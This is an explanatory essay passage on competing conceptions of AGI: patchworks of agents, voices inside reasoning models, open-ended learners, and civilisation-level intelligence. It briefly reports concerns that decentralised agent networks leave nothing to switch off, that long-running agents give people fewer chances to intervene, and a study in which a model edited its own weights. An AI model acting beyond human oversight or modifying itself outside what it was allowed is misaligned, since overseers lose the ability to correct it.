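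Any network becomes general if it can pass its hardest tasks to a person. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this could make the idea of a patchwork AGI trivial, so they ask who is in charge. If the network sets the objectives and uses people only for narrow, specialised or physical jobs, they would still call it a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. A law firm whose partners use agents for research would not qualify, because the partners decide what the agents work on.

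### When a group is one agent

Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of AI agents with both firms and markets. The difference matters because, of the two, only a firm can behave much like a single agent.

A firm can hold a view that most of its members reject. Christian List and Philip Pettit, philosophers whose work Tomašev and colleagues draw on, used such cases to argue that a group can be an agent in its own right. Suppose three AI agents run a company that will buy a factory only if it is both safe and cheap.

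| | Is it safe? | Is it cheap? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote on all three questions, the company's official position will be that the factory is safe and cheap but that the company should not buy it, which contradicts its policy. The company can stay consistent by letting the votes on safety and price decide, but it then buys a factory that two of its three agents would have turned down. A group that keeps its judgements consistent in this way has something like beliefs of its own, because its position can differ from the majority view of its members.

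A market can coordinate people who haven't agreed on anything. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises and people on other continents buy less coffee, though few of them have heard about the frost. The market makes use of scattered information in a way no single trader could. But it has no goal, and it can't make a plan or keep a promise. A patchwork of AI agents that worked like a market could do most of the work in an economy without being an agent itself, so there would be no single entity to question, switch off or sign a contract with.

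Tomašev and colleagues would look for a patchwork AGI in networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Here again, someone has to decide how wide is enough. They would also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, which would suggest something more like a firm. They accept that there may be no clear point at which a patchwork AGI arrives, in which case observers would have to follow trends instead. They want this monitoring mainly to help people keep such networks safe.

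### Voices inside one model

A single model might itself be a group of agents. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct answers. One of the researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, thinks AGI arrived with language models.

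Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in subjects such as logic, mathematics and science to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the responses and counted four behaviours typical of conversation: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them.

The share of responses containing question-and-answer sequences was 34.5 percentage points higher for R1 than for an ordinary model from the same family, and the share containing shifts of perspective was 21.3 points higher. For QwQ and its ordinary counterpart, the differences were 45.9 and 37.8 points. These figures are adjusted for the problem and the length of the text.

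The judge also estimated how many voices each response contained. When R1 rewrote a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, the judge found seven, including one that proposed alternatives and one that objected when a proposal changed the meaning. It found only one voice in the ordinary model's response.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the conversational style helps by altering the internal activity of a smaller model derived from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's activity into many components, each ideally corresponding to something recognisable. One of the 32,768 components was active mainly in conversation, at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened this component while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

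Strengthening the component raised the share of correct answers on 1,024 of these puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it the other way lowered the share to 23.8%. All four conversational behaviours became more common in the first case and less common in the second.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Over 250 steps its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. It also questioned and contradicted itself more, although the training didn't reward this. In another experiment, some models first learned from written dialogues and others from monologues that solved the same problems. The models that had learned from dialogues improved faster in later training. After 40 steps, the Qwen model that had learned from dialogues scored about 38%, and the one that had learned from monologues scored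 about 28%. For Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and about 18%.

This is good evidence that small models, at least, reason better when their text goes back and forth, but much weaker evidence that a model contains several agents. People can express surprise outside conversation too, as when someone doing a crossword alone says "oh, wait" on noticing a mistake. The altered model made almost six more checks per puzzle, but in their statistical analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute only a minor part of the gain to checking and similar habits. When they strengthened randomly chosen conversational components instead, accuracy improved by only about 4 points more than with random non-conversational ones. Most of the large effect therefore seems specific to the surprise component rather than to conversation in general.

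The count of voices is also open to doubt. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on 1,196 debates between people, with the speakers' names hidden, and its estimates closely followed the true number of speakers (a correlation of 0.86). But one person can write in several voices, as a novelist does with characters, and every debate had at least two speakers, so the test could not measure how often the judge would find several voices in one person's writing.

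The voices are also much less separate than the members of a firm. They share the same weights and write a single text, and none of them could leave and work elsewhere. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a reasoning model is a simulated group or one mind that simulates a group. They point out that, on some theories, human thought is an internalised conversation. If those theories are right, a model with many voices might resemble a single person more closely than a model with one voice does.

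### Individuals and copies

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that much of the discussion of AGI assumes that intelligence belongs to individuals. The assumption can be ontological, about what kind of thing has the intelligence. Most benchmarks, for instance, treat a single model as the thing with the ability. The assumption can also be methodological, as when researchers test each system by itself instead of among other agents. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues contrast the ontological assumption with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that firms, academic communities and even humankind are collective intelligences. They think researchers who aimed to match a group or a society would probably build very different systems. They also suspect that many AI systems cause unexpected harm because nobody tested them in a social setting.

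Their criticism applies to ARC-AGI-3, where one person or one machine plays each game alone. It applies less well to OpenAI's charter, which refers to "systems" in the plural and compares them with people across most of the economy. Todd's standard, the people an employer would hire for each job, is also collective, at least on the human side. Overlooking this difference can lead to unfair comparisons between a group of machines and one person, such as 10,000 agents and a single mathematician. It would be fairer to compare the agents with the whole profession, which had spent far longer than 88 hours on Navier–Stokes.

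It still makes sense to treat a model as one thing, however many copies are running, because all the copies have the same weights and so tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues note that a group made up of copies of one base model should have fewer conflicting aims. Copies are also easier to test than people. If a tester finds that one copy gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, the others probably do too, and a million such conversations will produce about 100 cases. Car makers recall every car of a model for the same reason when they find a design fault in one car's brakes.

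Similarity is a disadvantage when a group needs varied ideas. The 86% chance of finding a proof applies only if the agents' attempts are independent. If the copies share a blind spot, all 10,000 may miss the same things.

Copies with the same weights can also have different goals. If the buyer and the seller of a house both use Astra to negotiate, the two copies will work against each other, and nobody would call them one negotiator. The weights may matter even less to someone who has used the same assistant for a year. If the company replaces the model overnight but keeps the assistant's notes, accounts and unfinished jobs, the user will probably say that the assistant has improved, not that it has been replaced.

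## Could AGI be a learner that is never finished?

An assistant that keeps its notes and unfinished jobs while its maker replaces the model never reaches a final version, and neither does a person. The same person can be a child of six, a student of twenty and a surgeon of fifty, and others call them intelligent without waiting for a final stage. In the first sense of the process view, AGI would be this kind of learner, and its intelligence would lie in how it develops.

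### "Open Ended Intelligence"

Weinbaum and Veitas make the most thorough philosophical case in *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015). They start from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and argue that it relies on four unexamined assumptions.

| What the definition assumes | What Weinbaum and Veitas think it leaves out |
|---|---|
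| A boundary between the agent and its environment | How the boundary forms |
| An environment that exists independently of the agent | How agents and their surroundings reshape each other |
| Goals, which determine what counts as a reward | How an agent comes to have goals |
| Capacities to learn and to choose actions | The evolution or development that produced them |

Their argument about goals is the strongest of the four. A goal is a problem to solve, and they think general intelligence begins earlier, with identifying that problem. Giving an agent the goal of achieving everything would not help, because whatever it did for one purpose would work against another. Money spent on a boat, for example, can't also pay for piano lessons. An agent therefore needs a particular point of view before it can act intelligently, and Legg and Hutter don't explain how it gets one.

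The complaint about the environment is less convincing. Legg and Hutter's environments can respond to everything an agent has done so far, so they can include people who change their minds about the agent. But they leave out changes to the agent itself, such as a new sense organ or a damaged memory.

Weinbaum and Veitas propose replacing the question "what does it mean to be intelligent?" with "what does it mean to become intelligent?" They call the answer individuation, using the word as the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon did, for the process by which something becomes one thing. The word usually refers to an observer's decision about what counts as one thing. For Simondon, an individual is a fairly stable stage in a longer change, and it still contains tensions that can drive further change. Weinbaum and Veitas also draw on another French philosopher, Gilles Deleuze, for the idea that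 the person who experiences the world and the world of separate objects take shape together, with neither coming first.

A child learning to talk develops new goals along with new abilities. A babbling baby has no goal of learning English and doesn't know that words exist. Some sounds make a parent smile or fetch something, and the baby repeats them. "Ba" gradually becomes the word for a ball, which the child can then ask for. The parents change too, and may start using the child's own word for a blanket. A year or two later the child wants to hear the story about the bear again, a goal that no one supplied at the start and that could not have existed before the child had language.

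Weinbaum and Veitas also have an answer to the puzzle of the assistant with a new model. They describe a "fluid identity", a series of organised systems in which each shares most of its parts and relations with the one before, although the last may have little in common with the first.

But their concept is extremely broad. They think evolution deserves the name "General Intelligence" more than anything else, and they find limited intelligence even in rivers and weather systems. The concept is therefore hard to use for deciding whether a laboratory has built AGI. It is more useful as a reminder that a machine which pursues goals somebody else chose, however well, lacks the ability to form its own goals, which every child develops.

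### Novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, makes the idea of endless development more exact. It calls a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products can be anything that comes in a sequence, such as designs, proofs or game strategies.

Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after studying the first t products, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

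Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnable: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, there is always a later product that is harder to predict, and studying more of the past always makes any given later product easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues use the example of a student who reads a research laboratory's papers. Suppose the student's error equals T − t.

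| | Error on paper 4 | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading 1 paper | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After reading 2 papers | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After reading 3 papers | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors rise from left to right, so the work is novel, and fall from top to bottom, so it is learnable.

Both conditions are necessary. A television that shows random static stops being novel once the viewer has learned how the static is distributed, because the remaining prediction error never grows. If somebody keeps switching it to new and unrelated kinds of static, it continues to surprise the viewer, but the earlier kinds don't help the viewer predict the next.

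AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as open-ended if it is judged by the successive strategies it developed in training. Human experts improved their results against it by studying its play, yet it kept finding strategies that beat them. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, counts as open-ended only for a while, because its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. An open-ended system can also have large gaps in its ability. Other researchers found strategies that even amateurs could learn and that beat copies of AlphaZero, a later Go program.

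Hughes and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended, because developers trained them on fixed collections of data. An observer who had learned to model the same data would eventually find nothing new in the output. They allowed an exception for a model that combines old ideas in its working text while something outside the model checks whether the results are valid. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof fits that exception well because a computer could check it. But one proof doesn't show that a system will keep producing surprising results.

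They also made their claim about superintelligence, not AGI. They used "AGI" to mean roughly human-level performance across many tasks, which a system could reach and then stop developing. Someone could therefore accept their whole argument and still think of AGI as a finished product.

### Growing a mind

In *AI-GAs*, AI researcher Jeff Clune (2019) proposed using an AI-generating algorithm to build a system that develops by itself. He contrasted this with the manual approach, in which researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and hope that somebody will eventually fit dozens or hundreds of them together. An AI-generating algorithm would learn as much of the design as possible. It would need to automatically search for network designs, improve the learning rules, and create environments to learn in.

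Clune argued first from the history of computer vision. Researchers began by programming whole systems by hand, then designed only the features for a program to look for, and from about 2012 let networks learn those as well. The learned systems worked better. He also argued that evolution had already produced general intelligence in this way, starting with simple replicators. Evolution proves that such a process can work, but Clune admitted that it used an unfathomable amount of computation, so it doesn't show that anyone could get enough computing power to repeat it.

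Clune thought creating environments was the hardest part. In an early attempt called POET, he and three colleagues paired simulated agents with terrains, made small random changes to the terrains, and sometimes moved an agent from one terrain to another. According to Hughes and colleagues, the agents eventually solved terrains that direct training could not, because skills from one terrain were useful in another. POET would still run out of novelty once its agents could cross every terrain its software could describe.

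Language models then advanced by a different route, with a human-designed architecture and an enormous amount of human writing. Silver and Sutton are pioneers of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can't by itself take a system far beyond what people know, and that agents will soon learn mostly from their own experience. DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and produced 100 million more by working with a proof checker. The argument continues Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson". According to The Decoder's summary, Sutton argued there that methods with little built-in knowledge and massive computing power eventually outperform others.

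Silver and Sutton want an agent to learn from one long stream of experience instead of a series of short conversations. A health assistant could follow a person's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice to the results. The agent's rewards would come from the consequences of its actions rather than an expert's prediction of them, much as eating a cake is a better test of a recipe than reading it.

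They also let goals develop within limits. A user might ask to get fitter, and a neural network would turn that request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user became unhappy with the results, their feedback would change the reward. This puts them between Legg and Hutter, who take the reward as given, and Weinbaum and Veitas, who want goals to emerge from the process.

Progress in mathematics since 2025 fits their argument, but mathematics is an unusually easy case because a proof checker can respond at once and at little cost. The health assistant must wait weeks to learn whether its advice worked. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience takes time and think this might slow down AI that improves itself. They also warn that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. Investors have taken the idea seriously. Silver has left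 DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and *Era of Experience* (2026) says the company's first funding round was reportedly about one billion dollars.

### Sutskever's eager student

Ilya Sutskever's plan to release a "superintelligent 15-year-old" is the closest that the idea of a never-finished learner comes to a business plan. In a November 2025 interview, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as *Ilya Sutskever*, he says two terms have misled people. "AGI" caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", so it suggests a machine that can do everything. "Pre-training", the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, reinforced that impression because more of it made models better at nearly everything at once. People, by contrast, have a foundation of skills and learn the rest as they need it.

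Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Patel agrees that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first student, which would explain why they do so well on tests and then make silly mistakes in ordinary work.

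Sutskever wants to release the second kind of learner and let it train on the job, which he calls "a process, as opposed to you dropping the finished thing". Patel pointed out that OpenAI's charter describes a mind that can do every job, whereas Sutskever was describing one that can learn to do every job, and Sutskever agreed.

Patel then suggested that copies of the learner could take different jobs and the company could combine what they learned, which people can't do with their own minds. He thought the result might be superintelligent in practice even if no copy improved its own design. Sutskever replied that very rapid economic growth was possible, though he found its speed hard to predict.

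The plan depends on a method he has not disclosed, so outsiders can judge only the goal. He said that people's ability to learn proves some underlying principle exists, and that he has opinions about it but circumstances make it hard to discuss. According to The Decoder, he later clarified that existing methods would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

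### Learning after release in late 2026

Most language models still don't learn from their work the way Sutskever wants, because their weights stay fixed after release. A deployed system can adapt through text, such as the notes its harness saves, and its developer can later train a new version. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places AI systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, with models that have added memory in between.

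Silver and Sutton count adaptation through text as learning, and for many jobs it should be enough. If an assistant writes down that a client hates phone calls, it can act on that as well as a person who remembers it. Notes are less useful for skills that are hard to put into words, such as riding a bicycle.

Researchers have begun to change weights after training in new ways. In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and graded answers. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that the model studied its failures in mathematics and found an internal pattern that separated the answers it finished from those that ran out of space. It then weakened that pattern in its weights. Its accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, or about 32 problems. Downes (2026), in a comment that shares the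 title of the paper it discusses, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may come to see the paper as a turning point.

The result is striking, but the edit Faisal describes seems to have helped the model finish more answers rather than learn new mathematics. The model also needed someone to grade its work, whereas a newly qualified doctor has to learn from cases where nobody may ever find out the right answer.

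Robots and factories provide other examples. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU CDS, 2026) describes a world model, a program that predicts the results of a robot's actions, developed by a group at New York University. The model adjusts while the robot is planning if, say, an object turns out to be lighter than expected. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) used five years of data from the manufacturer Bosch, which kept introducing new product configurations, 25 in all. A model that learns about a new configuration can lose its accuracy on older ones, a problem known as forgetting. Storing all the old data and retraining repeatedly was often impractical because the machines produced so much of it. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. However, each of these systems learns only one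 kind of task.

### Does the learner still run an algorithm?

Someone who holds the algorithm view can accept all of this and point out that a machine that never stops learning is still running a program. Clune would agree, since he calls evolution an extremely simple algorithm. Weinbaum and Veitas themselves compare individuation to a program that rewrites its own code.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't settle which part should be called AGI. The rule of natural selection fits in a sentence, and it has produced bacteria and oak trees as well as people. Someone who knew only the rule would be very far from producing a human mind. The human mind also depended on the environments and history in which selection acted, which is why Clune wanted to generate environments as well as learning rules.

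How much the history matters depends on how quickly the learner learns. Suppose a thief steals a company's learning program but none of what it has learned. If the program can become a competent doctor in a week at any hospital, the thief has nearly everything of value, and we can reasonably call the algorithm AGI. If it needs ten years of varied work first, the thief has very little. Sutskever hopes for a learner as quick as a bright teenager, so he is close to the algorithm view, even though he describes deployment as a process.

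Machines also differ from children in that what they learn can be copied, which weakens the process view. A company can copy a trained network in minutes, while nobody can copy a surgeon's thirty years of experience into another person. The company could let one system learn for years, freeze it, and sell a million copies. Each copy would be a product, and having stopped learning would not make it less capable on the day of sale, though it would fall behind as the world changed.

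### Can anyone score a process without a fixed goal?

Legg and Hutter can rank agents because every environment in their scheme gives a reward. If a learner has no goal, there is no obvious way to tell whether it is doing better than another learner, or whether it is developing or merely changing.

Weinbaum and Veitas sketch a measure that doesn't use goals. It applies to a group of interacting parts, such as neurons or people, and combines two quantities, integration and operational complexity. Integration is the total uncertainty about the parts taken separately, minus the uncertainty about the whole group. It is zero if the parts behave independently. To calculate operational complexity, one divides the group in two in every possible way and measures how much each side's behaviour reveals about the other's, then averages the results for each size of division and adds up the averages.

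Four parts that each show 0 or 1 with equal probability give these scores, in bits:

| Behaviour of the four parts | Integration | Operational complexity |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | 0 |
| Two independent pairs, with each pair always matching | 2 | 2.33 |
| All four always matching | 3 | 2 |

The pairs have higher complexity, while the four matching parts have higher integration. Weinbaum and Veitas want a balance of the two but don't give a formula for combining them, so the measure can't be used to tell which group is more intelligent. They also write that independent parts have the highest operational complexity, but their formula gives zero. The measure doesn't account for meaning either, so two pairs of synchronised clocks would score as well as two couples who always voted the same way. Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge this, and they are not sure that anyone can quantify individuation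 in general.

A better reply, from Hughes and colleagues, is that an experiment can test open-endedness once someone has chosen an observer and a way of measuring error. Researchers could ask people to predict a system's next products, use a language model as the judge, or train a program to make the predictions. They have to make these choices before anyone sees the products, so that the observer can't adjust the standard to suit the system.

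The result still depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be novel but incomprehensible to a mouse, instructive to an engineering student, and already familiar to an alien who knows far more. Hughes and colleagues suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions came close to an ideal method called Solomonoff induction. But that method, like AIXI, favours explanations with short programs, so it brings back the problem of choosing a reference machine.

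A high score also would not mean that the products were good. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system set to explore all of mathematics might end up pursuing obscure theorems, and that nobody yet knows how to steer such a system effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

Silver and Sutton's approach avoids much of this difficulty because their agents always have a goal, even if it changes later. An examiner can score the agent against its current goal, just as a school can mark a pupil's French without knowing what the pupil will do in life. Those scores would not show how well the agent finds worthwhile goals, which is the ability Weinbaum and Veitas care about most.

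## Why do some researchers see AGI as a gradual process of a whole civilisation?

In the second sense of the process view, general intelligence already belongs to people, tools and institutions taken together, and machines are taking on a growing share of the work, so people shouldn't expect to find AGI in one place or to put a date on its arrival. This differs from a single learner that never stops developing, whose owner could point to the machines it runs on.

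Several writers have supplied parts of the case for this view, and the parts add up to roughly the following argument:

1. Most human problem-solving ability lies in language, tools and institutions, not in individual brains.
2. Past jumps in ability came from new forms of social organisation, not from better brains.
3. People build AI out of this shared store, and AI does its work inside these institutions.
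4. General machine intelligence will therefore grow through the whole arrangement, with no single bearer and no birthday.

People who accept some of these steps often reject others, and a few would rather drop the term AGI altogether.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on brains and civilisation

François Chollet defended the first premise in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, two years before he proposed his measure of learning efficiency. He attacked the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better one, which would design one better still, until people were far behind. He thought this treated intelligence as a brain in a jar that could grow regardless of its situation. He pointed out that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have learned one language with fewer than 5,000 words, would never have learned to read, and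 would have met few intellectual challenges. That person lacked everything other people have invented since. "Our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves," Chollet wrote. He expected civilisation as a whole to produce superhuman AI, and thought no such AI could then produce a better one by itself, any more than one person can.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

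| Chollet | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|
| A mind works only as part of a system that includes its body, surroundings and culture | The same is true of chimpanzees and mice, and people are still much smarter than either |
| Children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence | Evolution had no reason to prepare children for growing up alone, so this doesn't show how much information culture supplies |
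| People with exceptional IQs don't gain exceptional power | All human brains have nearly the same design, so they say little about what a very different mind could do |
| Only civilisation can produce a mind better than a human one | Go players built up their knowledge together over generations, and AlphaGo Zero passed them in three days |
| Civilisation already improves itself, at a roughly linear pace | Some feedback loops run far faster than others, and the world economy has grown exponentially |

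Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees is the strongest objection to seeing AGI as a process of a whole civilisation. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings and companions, but humans, a related species with a different brain, built rockets. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none came close to a six-year-old's command of language. Yudkowsky doesn't mention those cases, but they support him because they suggest that culture is of little use to a mind that can't absorb it.

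Chollet's premise holds in a weaker form. Human ability depends on brains and culture together, so it can't be split into a share from each, just as a field's area can't be split into a share from its length and a share from its width. But we can ask what explains a difference in ability. Culture explains most of the difference between an engineer today and an equally gifted person 10,000 years ago, since brains have changed little, while the brain explains most of the difference between a child and a chimpanzee raised in the same household. Chollet emphasised the first difference and Yudkowsky the second. A machine that learned much better than people do from the same libraries would differ from us mainly as the child differs from the chimpanzee.

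There is good evidence that culture matters a great deal to intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) draws some of this evidence from anthropology. Joseph Henrich documented small, isolated populations that lost technologies their ancestors had, presumably without any decline in individual brains, after the social networks that passed on difficult skills broke down. Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on ships and found that the crew works out the answer together, using its instruments and procedures, with no one sailor working it out alone.

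Chollet also claimed, more radically, that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. If the theorem ruled out general minds, there would be no point in looking for AGI in a single machine.

Yudkowsky replied with a simple rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. Someone who starts with no idea of the bias and then sees M heads and N tails should put the chance of heads on the next flip at (M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

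| Tosses so far | Chance of heads next |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| 4 heads, 0 tails | 5/6 |
| 150 heads, 75 tails | 151/227, or about 2/3 |
| Heads and tails alternating, 8 of each | 1/2 |

A program that always put the chance of heads at 73% would do slightly better than this rule on a coin with exactly that bias, and worse on most others, so the rule is more general. A person is more general still, because they would notice the alternating pattern in the last row and confidently predict the next toss. Under the theorem, none of the three could beat guessing if every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely. But the real world is full of patterns, so the theorem doesn't prevent one mind from being much more general than another.

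Chollet has since changed his emphasis. In posts quoted in *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he describes general intelligence as the ability to improvise in situations that neither evolution nor experience has prepared one for. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. On this view, a civilisation holds the known ways of doing things, but someone must still be able to find new ones.

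### Did past jumps come from better organisation?

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a short paper by three researchers who work with Google (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), states the second premise most clearly. It argues that earlier "intelligence explosions" each created a new social unit of thought rather than upgrading individual brains. In its account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then let each generation keep what the last had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy later let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could.

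Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who keeps the accounts for a grain store. The scribe records what comes in and goes out but doesn't understand what the accounts do for the economy as a whole. The researchers conclude that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

The accounting system could do something that the scribe could not, but it only handled grain accounts. The scribe could keep those accounts and also comfort a child or find the way home in the dark, so the scribe was more general than the system. The city of Uruk was more general than the scribe, but only because it contained thousands of people with different skills.

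The history of primates is also a poor example of progress without better brains. Bakshi cites the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's argument that the human neocortex, the outer part of the brain, grew so large mainly because social relationships are difficult to manage. If so, social life made better brains useful, and those brains then made a richer social life possible. Yudkowsky similarly infers from the fossil record that extra brain tissue brought our ancestors increasing returns over the last few million years. The second premise is much stronger for the period since the invention of writing, when brains hardly changed but institutions changed enormously.

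In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) explain how such growth can lead to more growth. They wrote the paper a year before *Open Ended Intelligence*, and it deals with society rather than the individual, the subject of the later paper. People who understand their environment better can change it more, and those changes create new problems for them to solve. Farming, for example, made food more reliable and allowed settlements to grow. People in larger settlements had to store grain, forecast the weather and get rid of waste. Solving those problems produced new knowledge and new specialists, who changed the settlements again.

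Veitas and Weinbaum propose this loop as an alternative to the Singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and then rapidly outgrows it. They see "a continuous transition rather than a singular event", in which intelligence gradually moves beyond the limits of biology. They prefer the term "intelligence expansion" to "intelligence explosion", but they say in a footnote that an expansion can include extremely fast explosions as well as slow developments. Their account is therefore compatible with most of the change happening in one year.

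They also claim that the characteristics of future agents don't matter much, because interactions shape a society far more than its members' individual traits do. That is plausible when the members are roughly alike. A network of merchants carries on much as before when one retires and a nephew takes over, but it would change completely if one merchant could be in every port at once and remember every price.

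Even a large group with a common aim can lose to one person. Yudkowsky cites a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people, who were led by four strong players and discussed their moves in an online forum. His explanation is that human speech is slow, which makes it hard for many brains to combine their efforts. Defenders of the second premise can agree, since they never said that adding people was enough. They could say that the same players might have won if they had been better organised. A single game of chess is weak evidence for either side, but it does show that a group's size is a poor guide to what it can do.

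### Language models as libraries and markets

The third premise is about how AI relates to the knowledge people have accumulated. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with two kinds of earlier invention. Writing, print and internet search are cultural technologies, which let people use what others have learned. Markets, bureaucracies and elections are social technologies, which condense a vast amount of information into something people can act on. An election result, for instance, reduces the opinions of millions of voters to a few numbers and loses nearly all the detail. A language model similarly condenses a large part of what people have written.

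Farrell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. In their view, the applicant is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training data, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and one of Farrell's co-authors, goes further in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). He finds it no more sensible to worry about a language model becoming an uncontrollable AGI than about a library's card catalogue running wild. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to individuals and dies with them, and "intellect", which is intelligence that a community has stored as signs, rules and habits. The alphabet took several acts of great intelligence to create. Millions of people who could never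 have invented it now learn it easily, though Charlemagne, an intelligent man, did not. Shalizi thinks language models offer stored intellect, not creative intelligence.

The claim about where models come from is correct, at least for language models, but the conclusion that they are only a kind of library looks much less plausible now. Shalizi wrote in April 2025 that these models do not reason or plan, and Farrell and colleagues thought that all artificial systems were still very far from matching humans at modelling the world and setting goals. Since then, agents built on such models have done things a library cannot, such as running errands across the web and solving a famous problem about the flow of fluids that people had not been able to solve.

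Farrell and colleagues themselves argue that a store of culture is not enough. Someone has to perceive the world, revise beliefs about it and think of new goals, or there would be nothing worth storing. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," they write. They see no reason in principle why a machine could not do this one day. They claimed that the large models of 2025 were not such machines, which leaves room for a later AI that is an agent.

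James Evans co-wrote both papers, but their views of AI are hard to reconcile. In 2025 he and his co-authors called it a fundamental mistake to treat large models as intelligent agents. In 2026 he and two other co-authors expected hundreds of billions of AI agents and described most of the minds in the coming intelligence explosion as non-biological. The change partly reflects a year of progress in agents. The later paper also relies on experiments by Kim and colleagues on several "voices" inside one model, but these experiments are weak evidence for a society of separate minds. Anyone using both papers to support the civilisation view has to decide whether AI systems are members of the society or tools it uses.

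Yudkowsky would draw a different lesson from the size of humanity's shared store of knowledge. Some researchers take this to show that no individual could hold general ability, but if people have already written down most of what they know, a better learner can absorb it quickly. Yudkowsky asked why a superhuman AI could not "eat the Internet", and language models have since done something close to that. A trainee lawyer spends years reading a tiny fraction of what a model processes in a few months of training.

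### Must a general intelligence belong to institutions?

Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, however, uses a legal example to argue that absorbing a culture's products is different from taking part in the culture. A model trained on court judgments has processed the results of legal reasoning, but it has never decided a dispute and then had later judges cite its opinion, limit it or explain why it doesn't apply. Common law develops through that practice, as each decision changes what the earlier ones mean.

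Bakshi lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, and taking part in institutions is one of the six that the paper examines closely. The economist Douglass North defined institutions as the rules and norms that people create to structure their dealings with one another. Bakshi argues that much of what people can achieve depends on such rules rather than on any one brain, so a machine outside them lacks part of general intelligence. The requirements are supposed to be independent, so improving a model's causal reasoning, for example, shouldn't be enough to meet this one.

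The paper's most specific argument draws on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that laws must meet eight conditions. For example, they must be public, clear, consistent and possible to obey, and officials must apply them as written. Bakshi thinks an agent can take part in a legal system, rather than merely be a tool of it, only if it can keep track of these conditions and act on them. This test is sensible, but it doesn't obviously require more than one mind, since a single lawyer or language model can notice that two clauses contradict each other.

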